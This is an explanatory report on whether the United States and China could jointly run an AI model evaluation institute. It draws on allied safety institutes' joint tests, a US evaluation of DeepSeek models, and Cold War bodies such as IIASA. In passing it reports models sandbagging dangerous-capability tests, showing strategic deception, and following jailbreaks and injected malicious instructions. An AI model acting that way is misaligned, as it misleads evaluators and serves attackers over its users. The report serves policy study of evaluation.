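# Jointly governed institutes for AI evaluation between rival states: lessons for their design

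## What is a jointly governed AI evaluation institute, and how close is one?

A jointly governed AI evaluation institute, or joint institute for short, would be a single technical body, with its own staff and facilities, that rival states run together to test advanced AI models. The rivals are chiefly the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models (the most capable models of their time). Nobody has set up such an institute. Its best-known forerunner is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna that the United States and the Soviet Union helped to found in 1972. An AI institute would be much harder to arrange, because IIASA studied problems that the two blocs shared, while an AI institute would have to examine products that each side regards as a strategic asset.

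### What an evaluation measures, and why a rival doubts it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. To find out whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example, a tester might build a small network with no internet connection, leave a security flaw in one of the machines and hide a file behind it. The model gets hacking tools and an instruction to fetch the file, and software records whether it succeeds. The tester repeats the run many times and then makes the task harder. A separate test of the safeguards checks whether the model refuses when an ordinary user asks for the same help, and how much coaxing it takes to get past the refusal.

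The result depends heavily on how the tester sets all this up. If a model gets the file in one run out of ten, its success rate for single attempts is 10%. If the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in ten attempts and more than 99% in fifty. A tester could honestly report any of these figures. The single-attempt rate matters for an attacker who would be caught after the first failure, while the rate over many attempts matters for one who can retry without penalty. Better tools, a longer time limit or a more skilful prompt will also change the results.

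So a government has grounds to question its rival's results even when nobody has cheated, and it will usually suspect a motive too. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC in November 2026 that American labs needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). After a remark like that, officials in Beijing would find it hard to see an American evaluation of a Chinese model as purely technical.

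Washington would also have doubts about a Chinese certificate of safety. A developer can submit a different version of the model from the one it deploys, or train the model to do badly on dangerous tasks. Ruling that out takes closer access than a company is likely to give a foreign government. Testers also have reasons to withhold the material that would settle a dispute. A good cyber test contains some of the instructions for an attack, and a developer can train a model on any test questions that become public.

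### Four meanings of "neutral"

A joint institute is supposed to get round this distrust by being neutral, but people use that word for at least four different properties.

- **Neutral location.** The institute sits in a country that neither rival controls, so that neither can send in its own police or switch off the power.
- **Balanced control.** Neither rival can outvote the other on the budget, the choice of director or the list of models to test.
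- **Impartial staff.** The people who run the tests report what they find, whichever government it embarrasses.
- **Repeatable methods.** Either side can run the same test on the same model and see whether it gets the same answer.

A body can easily have one of these and lack the others. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, spent decades selling cipher machines to governments, many of which were reassured by its Swiss location. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the firm in 1970 and had used rigged machines to read its customers' messages. The company was based in a neutral country, but one side of the Cold War had full control of it, and few customers could check the machines themselves.

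The reverse case is a purely national agency that publishes its test tasks, code and settings. Its seat, board and staff all belong to one country, but outsiders may still be able to repeat its tests. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run and alter it), a sceptic in the rival state can download everything and rerun the test. If the weights are secret, the sceptic needs the developer's permission to rerun it, even with the published code.

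Equal votes on a board would not guarantee impartial staff either, because an evaluator whose next promotion depends on a ministry at home could still slant a finding.

Repeatability requires the least trust of the four. Where both sides can repeat the tests, the case for a joint institute is weak, because they could test separately and compare results. An institute would have to justify its cost through work on the models and tests that neither side is willing to share.

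### What a joint institute is not

Three other kinds of body come up in the same discussions, and proposals often slide from one to another.

In a network of national institutes, each member does its own testing through its AI safety institute, meaning a government-backed body that tests advanced models or studies their risks, whatever its official name. The members compare methods and sometimes run the same test side by side. Such a network already exists, without China. It costs little, and no member has to let a rival's citizens into its buildings, but every result still comes from a member's national agency.

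An inspectorate checks whether states are following rules they have agreed to. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual example. Its inspectors verify that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and its board can report an offender to the UN Security Council. The United States and China have not agreed to limit the models their companies may build, so an AI inspectorate between them would currently have nothing to enforce. A joint institute would only produce findings and leave the governments to decide what to do about them. It could therefore start without such an agreement, which makes it easier to create than an inspectorate, though governments could also ignore it more easily.

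A joint laboratory would build frontier models, so the partners would share the finished models and the know-how that each now guards most closely. A testing institute can work on models that others have built. The two kinds of work overlap a little, because some evaluations involve retraining a model, for example to see what it will do once its refusals are removed, but altering a finished model takes far less skill and computing power than building one.

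### Where diplomacy stands

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, at the White House on 24 September and in Shenzhen in November. The AI arrangements date from the September summit, which launched a bilateral dialogue on AI but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' descriptions of the deal, which use almost the same sentences. The two governments would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for incidents. But the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November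 2026". Beijing kept writing "AI" even though the White House maintained that both sides had agreed to the new term, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a well-run channel would carry only the warnings that one government decides to send. It would involve no testing and give the other government no way to check those warnings.

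Beijing has also been cautious about how much importance to give the arrangement. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that the deal reflected the narrower American approach (safety and alerts) more than China's broader one, which includes ethical guidelines and multilateral cooperation. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China was willing to keep talking to Washington through an intergovernmental dialogue, but the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

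Expectations for November were higher. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying, in a speech in New York on the 10th, that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the public record of these talks comes to a joint institute. It still falls some way short, because governments can exchange testing methods without sharing an institution, and each can then decide whether to apply them to its own models.

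After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human, AsiaOne reported. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and asked that AI always remain under human control. Neither account mentions a session of the new dialogue, an exchange of testing practices or a shared technical body. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that more than a week later neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

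A testing institute could do little to check that understanding. An evaluation can show how a model behaves when an operator asks it to pick a target, but not whether an officer approved a particular strike, which depends on how an army uses the model.

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have announced no agreement to create a joint institute, and their published statements from September and November give no sign that they are negotiating one. They have a dialogue, have promised a hotline without publishing rules for it, and have said they want to compare testing methods.

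In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI safety, but Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An institute that only tests AI would not regulate it, though opponents might well call it a first step towards regulation. Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remain open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reported. A joint institute would need powerful chips to run frontier models, and its Chinese staff would use them, so it would probably need an explicit exemption from American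 export rules before it could open. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs seem likely to take up much of the time.

### Proposals for a body with both powers in it

The idea of international testing is older than this diplomacy. In 2023 Ross Gruetzemacher, Alan Chan, Kevin Frazier and colleagues, in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a consortium of AI developers and independent evaluators. They hoped coordination would address the young industry's shortage of different kinds of evaluators, its duplicated or misdirected effort, and its bad incentives. Their main aim was not to resolve rival governments' distrust of each other's results, so the proposal offers limited help with questions such as who gets a veto.

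The same year, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems and require audits. In May 2026 the company backed a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the body's likely tasks as developing safety benchmarks for advanced models, sharing information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinating policy on high-risk uses. The article does not mention a right of inspection. Developing benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, is close to evaluation, but a body can write a benchmark without running it on anyone's model.

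By September, OpenAI was asking Washington to lead an international effort on technical standards for frontier AI. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) reports that the standards would cover systems that improve themselves, and that the work would build on existing bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The article's headline also includes the question of whether China would be okay with this. China could reasonably object, because American leadership is the opposite of balanced control. If China joined on those terms, it would be accepting tests whose design it could not block.

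China, meanwhile, has founded its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, and the body is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, however. The press reports do not list the United States as a member.

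WAICO's declared aims are international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, in a speech covered in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The published aims do not include testing models, but they are broad enough that WAICO could take up evaluation later. If it did, American developers would be sending their models to an organisation in Shanghai in which their own government has no vote.

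## What do today's AI safety institutes do together, and who is left out?

The existing network of national institutes is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and neither is India, which has an AI safety institute.

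### A network without a laboratory

The network began in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its mission statement describes it as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world", according to the launch fact sheet (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The members agreed to cooperate on safety research, best practices for testing, interpreting test results, and global inclusion and information sharing.

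The network is only a forum, with no building or staff of its own. It meets in different cities, often alongside a summit or a research conference. Nobody can order a member to run a test or to accept another member's result.

In San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name and made the science of measurement central to its work. The UK became coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names and are now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Members still take part as national agencies with national aims. After the San Diego meeting, NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests"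 in the network's discussions.

Two members can work together without checking each other. In November 2024 the American and British institutes shared results from their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic. The tests were "separate but complementary", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Splitting the work this way lets them test more, but each institute can easily miss the other's mistakes. The network's own exercises are more useful here because several institutes ran the same test in some of them.

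### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with published weights. They used two public benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. The American institute also ran a third, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The institutes knew that the first two were too easy to reveal much about the model, but they wanted to see how well they could run a test together. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

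| Institute | GSM8K, accuracy (%) | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on output length and that their software extracted final answers differently. After the correction, Singapore's score was almost the same as the American one. The British score stayed a little lower, and its margin of error still does not overlap with the American one.

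The reading test had no such bug. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams had kept theirs basic. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. Both are legitimate measurements, the British one of what the model does with little help and the American one of what it can do when a tester works to improve its performance.

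That difference could wreck an agreement between rivals. If they had agreed that any model scoring above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill needed extra safeguards, scores like these would lead the American tester to demand the safeguards and the other two to clear the model, and no one checking for errors would find any. The rivals would have to agree on the instructions as well as the benchmark before anyone ran the test. The pilot teams drew a similar lesson and discussed registering the design of an experiment in advance.

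### Judging answers in ten languages

The network's next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore AISI published the first results in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account and lists every member except the United States as a participant.

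The institutes chose two models with public weights, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan repeated the Japanese tests and Australia the Mandarin ones, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. A third AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human markers from the institutes checked its judgements.

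Human markers judged on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, and the models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japan's own run, prompt injection (inserting instructions that override a model's original ones) worked on one model in 63.7% of attempts in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

The AI judge was less reliable than the testers wanted. It disagreed with the human markers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, it passed 40 that the humans had rejected and rejected none that they had passed. It also gave different verdicts on nearly identical stories about a gunslinger when the hero had an Afghan name instead of a Western one. Before rival governments could use an automatic judge to settle their disputes,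 they would have to agree on which judge to use and how to correct its errors.

Human markers also disagreed with each other. French and English markers reached different conclusions about whether similar answers contained usable instructions for wrongdoing. The test treated a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as an attempt to infringe copyright, but Canada's marker pointed out that the request was legal in Canada, where the copyright had expired. American and Chinese markers would have many more reasons to disagree.

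Two of the languages were Mandarin and Cantonese, but no institution from mainland China or Hong Kong took part. Australia marked the Mandarin answers, and Canada marked the Cantonese ones, applying the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A Chinese official could fairly object that the exercise measured what Australian and Canadian institutes consider acceptable in Chinese.

### Testing agents

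In July 2025 the network published its third joint testing exercise at its meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The exercise covered agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. The United States is again not listed as a participant, although the cyber testers used code from CAISI.

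Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but either involved a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or were easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password. The stronger model behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the weaker one in 23%. Small gaps between languages mean little, because two percentage points is only about three tasks.

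Two AI judges also assessed the agents' work. One disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. If a joint institute relied on such judges, their errors might affect one side's models more than the other's.

The UK led the cyber strand, working with the EU's AI Office and Australia. Two models with public weights made ten attempts at each hacking puzzle in two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79). The three institutes started from a common set-up and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. Making the output more random worsened one model's performance but not the other's. Doubling the amount of text a model could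 process on a task hardly helped.

This looks more encouraging than the pilot, where small choices moved scores by several points. The common starting point may explain part of the difference, since the pilot teams made more of their decisions separately. The results of individual runs still depended heavily on chance. On 57% of the Intercode tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so two honest testers who each ran one of those tasks once could easily have reported opposite results.

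Smaller groups of members have since continued the work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* explains that agents had struggled with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) therefore tested agents for leaks during routine tasks.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network set out eight points of consensus in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

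- state what an evaluation is for;
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its everyday performance;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- include estimates of uncertainty and make the test realistic;
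- consider different languages and cultures.

Chinese testers would probably agree to this list readily. The members left open five questions, some of which are harder to agree on: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to put first when money and staff are short, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, and what information to share.

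Canada's institute later proposed an answer to the last of these. It argued for as much transparency as possible, but would let evaluators withhold sensitive material such as jailbreaking methods and test data on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Allies can accept these exceptions, but they cover most of the tests whose results the United States and China would have the strongest reason to check.

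The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, as it completed its first formal guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance explains how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and keep logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It also builds on an existing NIST publication, so if China joined later, it would be adopting methods that American officials had done much to shape. The members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

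### China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's version of an AI safety institute. It debuted in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Its Chinese name, which describes it as a research network, is more accurate. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) shows that it links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science.

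The association mainly represents China in discussions abroad and advises the government. It does not test models and has no evident power over the companies that build them. Its leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. The arrangement also means Beijing does not have to put one organisation in charge of frontier AI safety.

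Some member organisations do run tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated 18 models across seven risk areas. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs of strategic deception in several, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted on QOSHE (2026). Other Chinese evaluations test for answers that could harm the country's image, and Singer and colleagues warn that the quality of the work is sometimes unclear.

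CAISI would therefore have trouble finding a single Chinese partner. CnAISDA could join the talks, but one of its members would have to do the testing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be an awkward choice because the US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2025.

### Testers without power

This mismatch stems from a problem that both countries share, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the "expertise-authority gap." The people who know how to test frontier models often have no power to act on what they find, and the agencies with that power often do not know how to test the models.

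CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let it examine their advanced models, but they do so voluntarily, and CAISI cannot stop a release. It is also not well protected from politics. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days in the job because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order.

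That order creates a classified process, led by security agencies in coordination with CAISI, for testing models' cyber abilities. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. This brings skill and authority closer together, but companies can still decline. Skill and authority are already closer on nuclear risks, where the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

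The Cyberspace Administration of China has real power because developers of generative AI services need its clearance. It focuses mainly on online content, algorithms and data. The industry, public security and state security ministries each control other parts of the field. None of these bodies specialises in evaluating frontier risks, and the laboratories that specialise in this work have no authority to set national security priorities.

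The gap may already have damaged one set of talks. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames the choice of delegates, who were diplomats and White House staff with no technical agency behind them. The *Foreign Affairs* essay instead describes the American team as technical experts who faced Chinese diplomats. Either account could explain why the talks achieved little, but a new president might have dropped the channel even if the delegates had been better chosen.

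A joint institute could supply testing expertise that both governments lack in some areas. Each government would still need to name an agency that could act on the findings.

### The American verdict on DeepSeek

The United States has already evaluated a rival's models on its own. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks of ability and security. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI did not need the company's permission.

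DeepSeek's R1-0528 model followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models in tests where an attacker tried to divert an agent from its user's task. Common jailbreaks drew harmful answers from it 94% of the time, against 8% for the American models, according to QOSHE's repost. DeepSeek's models also repeated what CAISI considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

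The jailbreak result is probably broadly right, because the gap is 86 percentage points and no difference in the network's pilot reached ten points. The exact size of the gap is less certain. Developers train their models to resist the jailbreaks they know about, so the choice of jailbreaks can favour one side. The hijacking figure is harder to interpret, since "12 times as often" could mean 60% against 5%, or 6% against 0.5%.

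DeepSeek had described its safeguards more favourably. In a paper in *Nature* the same month, its researchers rated the built-in safety of the original R1 as moderate, about level with an OpenAI model from May 2024. They said safety improved when they added the company's risk control system, which screens conversations from outside the model. The two assessments covered different versions and used different tests, so they do not directly contradict each other. But anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without that screening, so a fair comparison has to specify whether the model was tested with it.

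Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This gave Beijing an obvious reason to dismiss the results, even if every number was correct.

A jointly run test would have needed a different design. American and Chinese testers would have had to agree on which model versions to test, how many attempts to allow, and whether to include each company's outside filters. Each side could have supplied half of the jailbreaks, so that neither side's models had an advantage. Both teams would have run the full set separately and compared logs, as the allies did in the pilot. Markers from both countries should have graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, a precaution that Japan's team recommended after the language exercise. The testers would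 almost certainly have had to drop the section on party narratives, because the two governments would never have agreed on the correct answers.

Access would have been harder to settle. The Americans had unrestricted use of DeepSeek's weights, but the weights of most of the American models in the comparison were secret. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, but officials in Washington can easily hear that as a request for American technology.

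### From allies to rivals

The network's exercises give good reason to think that trained teams in different countries can produce comparable results if they agree on a set-up and share their code and logs. Agreement on general principles is not enough, since all three pilot teams accepted the same broad approach to the reading test and still reported very different scores.

But because the three teams were allies, they could treat Singapore's low maths score as a mistake and look for the cause together. If a Chinese institute reported a surprisingly low danger score for a Chinese model, the Americans would have to consider whether it had done so on purpose. The Chinese institute, in turn, might see a request for its code and logs as attempted espionage, with good reason if the logs recorded a successful cyberattack.

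The network has not had to face this in its joint exercises. It used mostly public test material, and every model it named came from a company in a member country. In the language and agent exercises, it also did not disclose which model earned which score, so no company or government had much to lose from a bad result. Because anyone taking part had so little reason to cheat, we cannot learn from the exercises whether the network's methods would catch a member that did.

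## Which technical bodies have rival states run together before?

The best evidence on how testers behave when their governments distrust each other comes from outside AI. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is the closest model for a jointly governed AI evaluation body. Iran and Israel are both members of SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

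### How IIASA came about

IIASA began in 1966 in Lyndon Johnson's White House, as a small part of the policy of "bridge-building". The United States aimed to contain Soviet power until it broke up or mellowed, and Johnson's advisers seem to have hoped that trade, travel and joint projects would speed the mellowing or make a break-up safer. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) traces the idea for IIASA to a working group that proposed an East-West university, where Westerners would teach Eastern Europeans farming and management.

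By November the plan was less one-sided. Francis Bator, a White House adviser, told Johnson that both capitalist and communist countries struggled to run factories, subways and hospitals, and could study the problem together. Johnson gave the job to McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, who now ran the Ford Foundation. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, deputy chairman of the State Committee for Science and Technology and son-in-law of the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin. Both men could reach the leaders of their governments, though neither was a diplomat.

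Bundy visited Moscow and four Western capitals in the spring of 1967. In a report he circulated widely, he argued for joint research purely on its merits and never mentioned bridge-building. Johnson and Kosygin then met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in the first US-Soviet summit for six years, and briefly discussed the proposed centre.

East Germany was the hardest problem, because Western governments did not recognise it as a state and West Germany opposed its full membership of international institutions, while Moscow wanted to raise its standing. In 1968 British officials arranged a meeting of experts at the University of Sussex and invited West Germans but no East Germans. Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, cleared a compromise with the West German foreign ministry and then hinted that Gvishiani could include an East German in the Soviet team. At the last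 moment the Soviets, Poles and East Germans stayed away, citing tension in Berlin.

The talks continued after that, and after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia two months later. In December 1968 the main negotiators met in Vienna and accepted Gvishiani's wish for a non-governmental body. Its members would be science academies and similar organisations, so an East German academy could join without any Western government signing a treaty alongside East Germany. The United States and West Germany held to this in 1972 by refusing to sign the intergovernmental agreement that France would have needed to host the institute.

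The institute's "non-governmental" status was partly a fiction. At a London meeting in 1970 that everyone called unofficial, all four negotiators confirmed for the record that they had authority to speak for their governments. But the status was useful because it also kept the Soviet Foreign Ministry largely out of the talks and gave Gvishiani more room to bargain. It may have mattered less by the end. After the founding, the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, reportedly said that he would have accepted East Germany in an intergovernmental institute too, though nobody could have counted on that in 1968.

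In 1970 Soviet officials hinted, in a confidential paper given to the chief American negotiator, that the centre that became IIASA might need an exemption from the US embargo on computer exports. The Americans chose not to take the hint seriously, and the Soviets did not pursue it. IIASA could do most of its work without the best American computers, but an AI institute would need chips, and Chinese negotiators would find it much harder to concede access to them.

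Twelve member organisations founded IIASA in London on 3 and 4 October 1972. McDonald concludes that the talks needed both political backing, which mattered more at the start, and the promise of worthwhile research, which mattered more at the end. Bundy's team had spent years asking leading academics whether they would work at the centre and what would attract them. No one can test what would have happened if either had been missing. Still, Richard Nixon inherited the project from a political opponent in 1969 and had the National Science Foundation pay for it. That funding would probably have been harder to justify if the project had been only a diplomatic gesture.

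### What IIASA studied, and what came of it

IIASA's first director, Howard Raiffa of Harvard, toured the members' capitals to collect ideas for projects. No project had everyone's support, so he chose a mixture with something for each member. The Soviets preferred work on methods, while Westerners thought the institute pointless unless it applied them to real problems. Raiffa included both, partly as a defence against political interference. The applied projects dealt with long-range problems, which governments were less likely to interfere with, and if they did, researchers could switch to methods for a while.

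IIASA's founders had agreed early to keep to peaceful subjects and avoid strategic ones, and its council interpreted this strictly. In 1974 Raiffa proposed a summer exercise related to the Law of the Sea negotiations, where scientists and others would meet informally and explore models of questions such as the economics of deep-seabed mining. The council refused because it considered the subject too political. Twenty years later, with the Cold War over, it readily supported research on global warming and other subjects under negotiation.

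The institute did well by its own standards. Scientists from East and West worked together there through 17 years of the Cold War on energy, farming, ecology, air pollution and other subjects, largely without government interference. James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Soviet mathematician, met at IIASA in 1981 and wrote at least 13 papers together there. Outside reviewers praised some projects and recommended strengthening or closing others, but they always recommended further support.

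IIASA had much less effect on governments. McDonald found little evidence that the understanding gained there systematically reached policymakers in any member country. Some who saw the Soviet system at work came away with a lower opinion of it. Zuckerman, who had chaired the planning, wrote in 1988 that there was "little to boast about" in East-West understanding.

IIASA's technical results sometimes had more influence than the goodwill it built. From 1986, a UN commission used RAINS, the institute's computer model of acid rain, as the main scientific support for negotiations on cross-border air pollution. The negotiators already had a treaty, signed in 1979, and needed calculations that both blocs would accept. A joint AI institute might likewise have little influence until the two governments faced a decision that depended on its findings.

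This account comes largely from one side. McDonald worked at IIASA and relied mainly on American documents, which were much easier to obtain, though the interviews for the study included Gvishiani and other Eastern insiders. McDonald acknowledges that a complete and balanced history has yet to be written. The least certain part is therefore what Moscow wanted from the institute and what it thought it got.

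IIASA makes a larger claim on its website, that a water pollution study from the 1980s is still the basis of modern water policy design in Japan, the United States and the former Soviet Union. McDonald's list of the institute's most praised work does not include that study. According to scilog, the Austrian historian Oliver Rathkolb looks for influence in people's careers instead, and has been analysing more than 700 personal records from IIASA and another Viennese institute. That history includes Petr Aven, a Russian economist who worked at IIASA and became a minister under Boris Yeltsin in November 1991. Aven's career shows that the institute could have influence through the people who worked there, but he took office only as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

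### SESAME

SESAME is a synchrotron, a machine that drives electrons around a ring so that they give off intense light, including X-rays. Scientists use the light to examine anything from battery materials to papyri too fragile to unroll. SESAME's members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Türkiye. The founders wanted it to produce first-rate science and to get people from countries hostile to one another working together.

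The idea for SESAME dates from 1993, shortly after Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the Oslo Accords. Eliezer Rabinovici, an Israeli physicist and one of the founders, writes in *From dreams to beams* (2023) that some future members had no relations with each other. The founders therefore had each state send its membership papers to UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, as the founders of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had done in the 1950s. IIASA had solved a similar problem by excluding governments from membership, whereas SESAME admitted governments and used UNESCO as an intermediary.

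Germany donated an old synchrotron from Berlin, and Jordan, which had diplomatic relations with all the parties, provided the land and building. SESAME was formally established in 2004, but the building stood almost empty for years because the members could not fund a new main ring. In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Türkiye each pledged $5 million, with Israel's offer conditional on others joining in. Rabinovici reports that Iran still has not paid and blames sanctions. The laboratory opened in May 2017, and its 2022 budget was about $5.3 million, far less than that of any other modern synchrotron.

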